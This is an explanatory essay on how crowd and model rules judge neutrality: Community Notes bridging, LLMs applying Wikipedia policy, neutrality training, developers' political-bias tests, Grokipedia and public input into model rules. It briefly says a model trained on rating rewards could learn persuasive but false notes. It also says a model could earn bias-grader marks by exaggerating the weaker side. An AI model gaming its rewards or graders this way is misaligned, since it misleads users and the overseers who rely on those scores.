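Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if it passes a bridging test, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current formula for the main part of the system:

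predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is a general average, and *i*ᵤ is higher for raters who rate all notes generously. *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's, and their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms. To appear, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some other conditions. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

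X never asks raters about their politics. Its program infers their viewpoints from past ratings, and the inferred viewpoints correspond closely to left and right. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one dimension of viewpoint "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow. For now, a note supported by both left and right could pass even if raters were divided along another line, such as ethnicity, which often divides raters on toxicity.

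To apply the formula to the voter identification answer, treat "this answer is slanted" as a note and each vote for "slanted" as a helpful rating. Let μ + *i*ᵤ be 0.5 for everyone, which means that each rater calls about half of all answers slanted. Give supporters of the laws a viewpoint of 1 and opponents a viewpoint of −1. The supporters' average rating is 1 and the opponents' is 0.33, so the best fit satisfies

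1 = 0.5 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ
0.33 = 0.5 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ.

Adding the two equations gives an *i*ₙ of 0.17, which makes *f*ₙ 0.33. The note fails, and so does the opposite note, "this answer is not slanted", which has an *i*ₙ of −0.17. The answer therefore gets no label.

Now suppose that 100 more supporters join and all vote "slanted". The share of votes for "slanted" rises from 60% to 96%. But the supporters' average is still 1 and the opponents' is still 0.33, so the equations don't change and *i*ₙ stays at 0.17. If the four opponents who voted "not slanted" switched to "slanted" instead, *i*ₙ would rise to 0.5.

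This calculation leaves out a penalty that X uses to keep *i*ₙ near zero until a note has many ratings. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on *f*ₙ, so the program tends to attribute support to viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. With the penalties included and the raters' own values held fixed, *i*ₙ in the example is only 0.08, and the 100 extra supporters raise it to 0.14. With ten unanimous raters it would be 0.26, and reaching 0.40 would take about 36, or fewer if the raters called less than half of all answers slanted.

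The rules therefore give very different results on the same votes:

| Rule | Result for the voter identification answer | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slanted, 6 to 4 | Protection for the minority |
| Soft label | 60% slanted | A decision |
| Dawid-Skene, with reliability estimated from the raters' other votes | Not slanted, 94% confidence | Protection for the smaller camp |
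| Jury with equal seats | Slanted, 8 to 4 | Jurors who can explain their votes |
| Bridging | No label | Coverage and speed |

### What happened when X adopted bridging

Before switching to bridging in February 2022, Community Notes used a strict majority rule that showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Under bridging, fewer notes were judged either helpful or unhelpful. Raters became less clearly divided into two opposing groups, although the share of negative interactions between the groups rose from 32% to 39%. Raters had seen a banner explaining the new rule, so some may have changed how they rated.

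Bertani and colleagues also asked ten outside evaluators to judge 160 of the notes. Notes from after the change scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but a gap that large could easily be due to chance. So there is some evidence that bridging weakened partisan voting, but little that it selected better notes. The system was also growing and changing at the time, which could explain part of either result.

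The evidence that notes work once they appear is much stronger. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts that got a note with similar posts that did not. A note reduced later reposts by 61.2%, with a weaker effect on political posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and found a 46.1% reduction.

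Over a post's whole life the reductions were much smaller, 14.9% in the first study and 11.6% in the second, because most notes arrive late. In Chuai and colleagues' data, half the notes took more than 18 hours to appear, while a typical post got half its reposts within about six hours. They estimate that showing every note after two hours would have cut total reposts by 52.3%. These figures measure the effect of showing a note, and a note chosen by majority vote might have had the same effect.

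### Notes that never appear

Between November 2025 and August 2026, volunteers and AI programs proposed 857,256 notes on X, and about 11% of them (91,670) appeared. Meta, which adopted a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, published only 6%. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concluded that such notes could improve online discussion if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation.

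Many notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the main system's other conditions but fell short on *i*ₙ. About a third would have passed with more ratings of the same kind. He proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this added 35,945 notes. Randomly selected raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had approved (85.8% positive ratings against 86.5%).

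A developer can pay for the missing ratings, but that won't make the raters agree. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that when a post attracted several notes, their writers disagreed 69% of the time about whether it was misleading. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes on contentious political issues rarely reach consensus. Because bridging requires support from both sides, one side can then block a correction by refusing to accept it, even when the evidence is clear.

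A developer that used bridging for its labels would have the same gap on divisive questions, where it most needs a neutral verdict. If it dropped every item that failed the bridging test, its model would train mostly on uncontroversial questions and learn little about how to answer divisive ones.

Raters can also abuse the power to block a note. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress targeted notes, and other work in which accounts feigned agreement across party lines to get notes through. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that X gives all raters equal influence after allowing for viewpoint, and suggest adding a measure of each rater's quality. A developer that did this would have to check that the measure did not score raters as poor because they dissented, as the Dawid-Skene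 model can.

### Notes written by AI

X has let outside AI programs propose notes since September 2025, but only people can rate the notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the most productive program, which their team at X built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that appeared, while taking up only 22% of raters' effort.

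It achieves this partly by choosing its subjects. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, and another deletes proposed notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers' time, since a note needs about ten ratings to have a chance of succeeding. It probably also steers the program away from subjects on which the two sides will not agree.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Left-leaning raters favoured the AI notes by nearly as much, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

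About 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human notes. X's rules made the AI writer wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

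Developers can also train a model on these ratings. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which a reward model predicts how people of various viewpoints would rate a draft, calculates the resulting *i*ₙ, and uses it as the reward. A draft would have to please both camps to score well, whereas ordinary preference training can give a high score to a draft that pleases only the larger one.

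They also warn that the model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but false, or adopt a bland, inoffensive style. X has since trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data, and that model writes many of the notes in Miller and colleagues' figures. Its success shows that such training can produce notes people approve of. But approval is weaker evidence of accuracy when a model has been trained to get it, so a developer would need to check the facts separately.

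### Counting votes or weighing reasons

All of these rules use only the votes. The editor who closes a Wikipedia discussion also reads the voters' reasons and may give little weight to votes cast without regard to policy.

Suppose the developer's guidelines define slant by due weight, and three of the six raters who voted "slanted" wrote only that one side got three sentences and the other got one. A closer would largely discount those three votes, because those raters judged by equal space, which the guidelines reject. If the four raters who voted "not slanted" argued from the sources, the closer could reasonably choose that label despite the majority.

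The Dawid-Skene model gave the same label, but for a worse reason. It gave less weight to raters who often disagreed with the larger camp, whereas the closer discounts an argument and has to explain why. A rater who thinks the closer misread the guidelines can appeal on those grounds. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can check its arithmetic, but a volunteer whose note fails has no argument to dispute, only a score that depends on many strangers' ratings of other notes.

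A closer can also side with the evidence when one camp rejects it. Under bridging, a sentence calling homeopathy a pseudoscience would have been hard to approve if homeopathy's defenders had been one of the two camps, but Wikipedia's editors could approve it by citing medical sources. People can abuse that power, as happened on the Croatian Wikipedia, and closers are scarce and work slowly.

A developer could use bridging to decide which items need a closer, a reviewer who reads the reasons and writes a decision. A label that both camps support can go straight into the data. The voter identification answer, with an *i*ₙ of 0.17, would go to a closer, and the developer would keep the original six-to-four split with the decision.

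## Can a model apply a neutrality rule that a community wrote?

Reviewers who read every argument are scarce, so developers often have a language model apply the written guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic both use models to grade political bias. On Wikipedia, the people who apply the neutrality policy have also written it and argued over hard cases, while a model gets only the text. In a test of models from early 2024, GPT-4 could usually neutralise a sentence that an editor had flagged, but it and two other models were poor at predicting which sentences editors would flag.

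### The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus

The test used the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which Pryzant and colleagues described in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2020). They went through 423,823 Wikipedia revisions from 2004 to 2019, kept those in which editors gave neutrality as the reason, and filtered out changes that only affected things like grammar. Each resulting pair contains the passage an editor objected to and its replacement. In one pair, the editor removed "unfortunately" from a sentence about a language that people in Java rarely use.

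The corpus covers only biased wording, such as loaded adjectives, phrases that make a claim sound more or less certain than it is, and assumptions about groups. A model can look for these without any outside information. But the labels don't cover due weight or sourcing, which take up much of Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The AI answer on voter identification has no obviously loaded words, and the dispute is over whether one side should get three sentences and the other side only one. A model could label every item in the corpus correctly and still be unable to settle that dispute.

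Each label also records one editor's opinion at one moment, without the rest of the article or any discussion on the talk page. The "neutral" half of a pair is the passage after one correction, so it may still contain other problems.

### Finding biased sentences

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label 300 passages from the corpus as biased or neutral. Half the passages were from before a correction and half from after. The instructions included either no definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's own guidelines, or those guidelines with extra detail on biased language. The researchers tried each version with and without ten labelled examples from the same topic.

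The average accuracy across all models and instructions was 58%, and guessing would get 50%. The best combination, GPT-4 with Wikipedia's guidelines and no examples, got 64% right according to the paper's summary and 63% according to its results table. Without any definition, GPT-4 got 59%. With only 300 passages, a gain of four or five points could easily be due to chance, though the policy text may have helped a little.

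ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium made opposite kinds of mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased. Given its accuracy, this means it flagged about 87% of the biased passages but also about 79% of those that editors had already corrected. Mistral-Medium called too many passages neutral, and GPT-4's errors were balanced between the two kinds. Switching models could therefore produce very different labels from the same guidelines, so a developer should record which model and version produced each label.

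All three models did best when a passage contained an obviously subjective word, but such words sometimes misled them. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 objected that the passage stated an opinion as fact, even though the passage attributed the opinion to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's policy requires.

Such errors would matter more outside the test, where biased sentences are less common. On average, the models correctly labelled 63% of biased passages and 53% of neutral ones. If 50 of 1,000 sentences were biased, the models would correctly flag about 32 and wrongly flag about 447 at those rates, so 14 out of 15 flags would be mistakes.

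Some of the models' apparent errors may come from flaws in the corpus. Pryzant and colleagues found that about 6% of its changes were unrelated to bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues simulated the effect of these changes and found it small, but the simulation doesn't cover cases where another editor would have disagreed. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier study by Recasens and colleagues, crowdworkers who knew that a sentence contained a biased word identified it only 37% of the time.

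Current models are far more capable than these three, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test with models from 2025 or 2026, so the 64% is a poor guide to what models can do now. Supplying a written definition may still make little difference. When Vlahos and colleagues removed their definition in the 2026 audit of Wikipedia and Grokipedia, about 86% of the models' ratings stayed the same.

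### Rewriting them

Ashkinaze and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased passages and compared the results with the editors' corrections. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its deletions matched theirs. Leaving aside common words like "the", it changed about 14 words per passage and the editors about four. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted.

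When a simple prompt also told the model to change only what was necessary, the share of its deletions that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%, but the share of the editors' deletions that it also made fell from 77% to 67%. In another version, GPT-4 critiqued the passage before revising it. Given a caption about "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", it replaced "noted" with a longer phrase saying that he was widely recognised for his contributions to photography, which is no more neutral.

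The editors weren't always right either. One passage stated that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". Ashkinaze and colleagues also preferred GPT-4's version of a passage about a wrestler because it removed the word "gimmick", which the editor had kept. That example is less convincing, since "gimmick" is the ordinary term in professional wrestling for a performer's character.

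### Training a model to give neutral answers

A developer can also train a model on examples of neutral writing. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* with only 300 answers to questions on 89 disputed topics, such as lowering the drinking age in the United States.

Four writers of different genders, races, religions and countries of residence wrote the answers, including some that were deliberately one-sided. They criticised one another's drafts, usually over one to three rounds, in a process a little like a Wikipedia talk page. They dropped any draft that wasn't approved after two rounds of revision, so the subjects where it is hardest to agree on what is neutral may be missing. Three to five people then scored each answer from 0 to 5, and an answer counted as neutral if its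 average score was at least 3.

The researchers started with Google's PaLM 2 and trained it in three steps:

1. They trained the model to imitate the 132 best answers.
2. They trained a reward model on the scores of all 300 answers, including the bad ones.
3. They had the model write new answers and adjusted it so that the reward model scored them higher.

They trained only small sets of added parameters, about four million for the reward model, and left the original model unchanged. This makes it harder for a model to memorise such a small set of examples.

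For the test, they put ten question templates to each model on the 89 training topics and 30 new ones, making 1,190 questions. Some templates pushed for agreement, for example by asking whether everyone should support a policy. Gemini 1.5 graded the answers. Combining the results for old and new topics gives these figures:

| Version of PaLM 2 | Graded neutral | Contained supporting details | Oversimplified |
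|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no added instructions | 41% | 56% | 34% |
| Untrained, with instructions | 80% | 35% | 58% |
| Trained to imitate good answers, with instructions | 97% | 60% | 31% |
| Conventional reinforcement learning, with instructions | 96% | 79% | 38% |
| The three-step method, with instructions | 99% | 85% | 9% |

Instructions alone nearly doubled the share of neutral answers but made the answers less informative, and leaving out information makes it easier to avoid offending anyone. The three-step method made answers both more neutral and more informative. It worked as well on the new topics as on the old ones, so the model had learned something more general than a set of 89 answers.

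The last gain in neutrality, from 97.06% to 99.08%, is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to about 24 of the 1,190 answers and Gemini's labels differed from the human ones on 5% of the original 300. No comparable panel of people scored the trained models' answers. The measure of supporting details also doesn't check whether the details are true. One sample answer from the trained model included the claim that 18 states had laws against partisan gerrymandering, which would count as a supporting detail even if it were false.

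Gemini agreed with the human labels 95% of the time, compared with GPT-4's 64% on Wikipedia's corrections. Gemini is a different model, but it also had an easier task. Nearly 30% of the 300 answers covered only one perspective or used insulting language, whereas two versions of a Wikipedia sentence may differ by a single adverb.

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed Wikipedia's rule. Their writers read the neutrality policy, but the researchers chose not to rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, so that people would feel the model represented their views. They excluded topics with a scientific consensus, which avoids the worst false balance. Even so, the model learned a standard closer to what people on both sides find acceptable than to Wikipedia's standard of representing views in proportion to reliable sources. A high score shows that a model can learn a definition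 of neutrality from a few hundred examples, but the developer still has to choose the definition.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

The two developers' own tests use other definitions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides, such as one for an essay favouring Democratic health care policy and one for an essay favouring Republican health care policy.

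| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts against a model | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving its own opinion, covering one side selectively, refusing without good reason | Helping one side more than the other; separate scores for ignoring opposing views and for refusing |
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Source of the standard | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's own account of even-handedness |
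| Closest meaning of neutral | Equal treatment, with some concern for how the user feels | Equal treatment |

OpenAI scores bias from 0 to 1. Its older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but most conversations are not about politics. If one response in 100 were political, the same estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of political responses.

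In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. A Claude model was the grader in both cases. The score rose because Mythos 5.1 treated requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion more equally. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

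Anthropic checked its grader by comparing it with others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise had agreed on 85%. The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because two graders will agree often if nearly every pair passes. If each of them called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree 82% of the time, and 92% is only a little over halfway from there to perfect agreement. Two models can also share a mistake, since developers train them on much of the same text.

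The graders also interpreted the instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The resulting gap in scores was largest for Llama 4. People also interpret written guidelines differently, and on Wikipedia they would argue about it on a talk page.

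*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found a wider gap between graders. It adapted Anthropic's procedure to 11 models from nine developers, writing on 14 topics in 16 languages. The main grader, a Gemini model, judged 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. Across three graders from different developers, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, a much bigger difference than the three points separating the top four models in Anthropic's test. The three graders agreed on which topics were worst, so their judgement of where a problem lies seems more dependable than any overall score. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics for every model.

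Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model to write neutrally on a topic, and measured where the text fell between the model's own arguments for and against. Of the variation they could trace to language, topic or model, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. Some of the language effect may come from how the prompts were worded after translation, and ordinary differences in wording within one language had a larger effect than all three factors together. A developer that has tested a neutrality rule only in English still can't assume its model applies the rule the same way in Greek.

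Neither company's test checks answers against reliable sources. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that voter impersonation is common, and another for one arguing that it is rare. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in the two essays is similarly strong. If the evidence is lopsided, a model that represents it accurately could lose marks, and the easiest way to regain them would be to exaggerate the weaker case or understate the stronger one. The test works better for requests about values, where neither side's case depends on a disputed fact.

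### An encyclopedia without editors' consensus

Grokipedia goes further than these tests, because xAI's model Grok both writes the articles and rules on complaints about them. It began with about 885,000 articles and now has over six million. Readers can suggest a change through a form, but they have no formal way to discuss it with other readers and reach consensus. A Wikipedia request for comment takes weeks. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that Grok typically ruled on a suggestion in about three minutes in the first few months.

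The rulings stopped around April 24, 2026. When DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August, 13,002 suggestions in their sample were still pending, and they found no sign that any article had changed since April. The public log of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it began to show many accepted suggestions as rejected. For example, it listed nine of ten approved changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

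Several studies have compared Grokipedia's text with Wikipedia's. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes one that compared nearly 18,000 of the most-edited English Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. Many of the pairs were closely similar, but Grok had rewritten 66% of the articles more extensively. Overall, Grokipedia still drew on left-leaning news sources, much as Wikipedia does, but it shifted towards right-leaning ones in articles on religion, history, literature and art.

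The Dublin researchers also found that Grokipedia had fewer references per 1,000 words, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found many more citations. Both can be right because Grokipedia's articles are longer. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that Grokipedia used more questionable sources and sometimes cited conversations with the Grok chatbot. Citing these conversations breaks the link between a claim and an independent source, which Wikipedia's verifiability policy exists to protect.

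Grokipedia's wording differs most clearly from Wikipedia's in biographies. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two sites' articles on 1,614 American politicians, using a program that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. Among the politicians they first examined in February, the program rated 89% of Republicans' biographies as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies showed almost no average difference. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the estimated conservatism of the text rose with the politician's own conservatism about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most conservative politicians' articles sounded more conservative on Grokipedia, and the most liberal politicians' articles sounded more liberal.

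Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their program can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program then rates the author as almost certainly conservative. Accurately describing a politician's views doesn't necessarily break a neutrality rule. However, *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) provides other evidence of a change in tone. It found that Grokipedia largely kept Wikipedia's narrative structure but used more moralised language and emphasised conflict more.

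These comparisons can't isolate the effect of replacing editors with a model, because Grokipedia also has different sources and a different owner. Vlahos and colleagues note that it offers no definition of neutrality of its own. A fairer experiment would give one model Wikipedia's policy and a fixed set of sources, then compare its first drafts with versions that opposing editors had challenged and revised. Grokipedia does show that the process for disputing articles is fragile when it depends on one company's software, whereas on Wikipedia another editor can take over if one stops answering complaints.

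### Readers and editors as judges

People outside Wikipedia may find a model's edits more neutral than those of Wikipedia editors. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 American crowdworkers a biased passage with two corrections, one by GPT-4 and one by a Wikipedia editor, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. In a smaller follow-up that allowed ties, participants rated the two versions equal in 21% of cases but still chose GPT-4's more often than the editor's.

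Part of that preference may have little to do with neutrality. GPT-4 also tidied grammar and style, and developers train such models to write in ways that people like. An experimenter could check this by making the same grammatical corrections to both versions, so that only the neutrality corrections differed. The crowdworkers also saw the passages without the article or its sources, so they could judge whether a sentence sounded fair but not whether the article gave a view its due weight.

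Editors have knowledge that the policy text doesn't contain. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who used language models in their work. Experienced editors could revise a model's output to fit Wikipedia's norms, and other editors responded well to the results. Newcomers relied on the model to fill gaps in their knowledge, couldn't tell what needed fixing, and were more likely to have their work rejected. The sample is small, but the results fit the finding that giving GPT-4 the written guidelines barely improved its detection of bias.

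The change from "can treat" to "treats" shows that a single editor's correction is not necessarily the right answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a panel of Wikipedia editors would be a better standard. The panel would need access to the sources, and on political subjects it would need members who disagree with one another.

The public's judgement matters most when the question is how an answer comes across. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. More users trusted the answers when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral. If people in both parties perceive the same slant, the developer has good reason to look at the wording. But their impression can't show whether the answer misrepresents the evidence,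 because most of them won't have checked the evidence.

For the voter identification answer, a developer could compare a model's labels for tone with those of a politically mixed panel, and its labels for accuracy and due weight with those of people who have read the research. A model that matches the panel on tone in 95% of cases may still do little better than chance on due weight, and a single combined score would not show this.

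## Could a model's behaviour rules be written and amended like Wikipedia policy?

Wikipedia's editors write and change its neutrality rules in public. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour and accept comments, but their own staff decide what to change. Since 2023, both companies have run experiments in which members of the public helped shape the rules. Researchers wrote the final wording from the participants' answers without asking them to approve it.

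### Who writes and changes the rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes the text and trains its models to respect the limits it sets. Businesses that build products on the models can direct them within those limits, and users can direct them within the limits that OpenAI and the businesses set.

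According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, and staff from departments such as research, safety, policy and legal approve the final text. Most changes start with public feedback, an ambiguity that staff notice in testing, a new safety policy or a new product. OpenAI says it was pleasantly surprised that staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. Wikipedia's editors also aim for consensus, but the people who have to agree at OpenAI all work for one company.

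They also change their rules faster than Wikipedia does. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October rewrite brought the total to five in under 14 months.

Outsiders can compare the versions, as Mowshowitz (2026) did in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can. OpenAI had also removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it described as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that neither is a matter of style. A Wikipedia editor with a similar complaint could undo the change or open a request for comment, whereas Mowshowitz could publish his objection but couldn't make anyone at OpenAI answer it.

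Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, credits several Claude models as authors too, and thanks outside reviewers. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that it is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution and has Claude generate further training text from it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers can send Anthropic feedback if they think an answer departs from the constitution. Which outsiders might have a larger role in shaping or applying it was still an open question when Lawfare discussed the document.

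Mowshowitz describes the Spec as rules of action and the constitution as an account of character. A critic can quote a rule and show that an answer broke it. An account of character gives the critic more reasoning to argue with, but it's harder to prove that a single answer about election law was out of character.

### What the two documents require on politics

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the current Spec, a model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In March 2026, OpenAI classed objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user could request a one-sided essay on voter identification, but the model shouldn't start favouring one side because it has guessed the user's politics. OpenAI also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity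 in products such as ChatGPT through its own system messages, which are standing instructions it can add to a conversation.

Other political rules have had more force. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version by level, and users could not override the ban on helping to manipulate political views through targeted messages. That version's objectivity rule was close to Wikipedia's policy in requiring the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support.

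Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people of every political view. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. When Claude argues for a position, people who hold that position should recognise the argument as theirs. This restraint applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike the answer.

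Both companies thus roughly separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. In the debate over voter identification laws, how often impersonation happens is a question of fact, while how many eligible voters a society may turn away to prevent it is a question of values. But neither principle settles whether a model may give opponents of the laws three sentences and supporters one.

### Rules written by the public

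Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, ran the first large experiment in 2023 (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked what rules an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 each, so most of them judged only a small part of the list.

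Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and it found two. The researchers then looked for statements that both groups supported, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

score = product over all groups of (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes).

The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from scoring near 0 or 1. Multiplying the groups' scores protects a small group from a large one, as bridging does. If one group has 900 people and another has 100, a statement supported by 90% of the first and 80% of the second scores about 0.72. A statement supported by 99% of the first and 30% of the second scores only about 0.30, although it would beat the other statement in a plain vote by 92% to 89%.

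The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. About half the ideas in the result also appeared in the constitution Anthropic was using at the time. The public's version emphasised objectivity and impartiality more. One of its principles favoured the answer with the most balanced information from all sides.

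Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution, using a model's judgements in place of human preference labels. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers tested, such as age and disability, but the two models' political leanings were about the same on a test based on opinion polls. A written preference for balance didn't measurably change the model's politics, perhaps because both models had already been trained on the same text.

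The score also excludes anything that divides the groups. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, and the constitution has no rule on that question. A developer who selects rules this way will get general principles that most people like but little help with the cases they disagree about. Participants also did not get to vote on the reworded principles, so anyone whose statement lost its meaning when it was merged with others could not object.

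### Rules inferred from people's choices

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than propose rules. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, then looked for disagreements between the people and the model.

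People and the model agreed on about 80% of comparisons. Their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average can hide low agreement on particular topics. For example, 95% agreement on two-thirds of the prompts and 50% on the rest would still average 80%, even though 50% is no better than chance when choosing between two answers.

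OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read people's rankings and written reasons and drafted new wording, and a model checked whether the reasons supported it. In the other, a model drafted the wording, and the model that ranked answers then used it, to test whether its rankings moved closer to the public's. The researcher noticed some subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read answers from millions of people.

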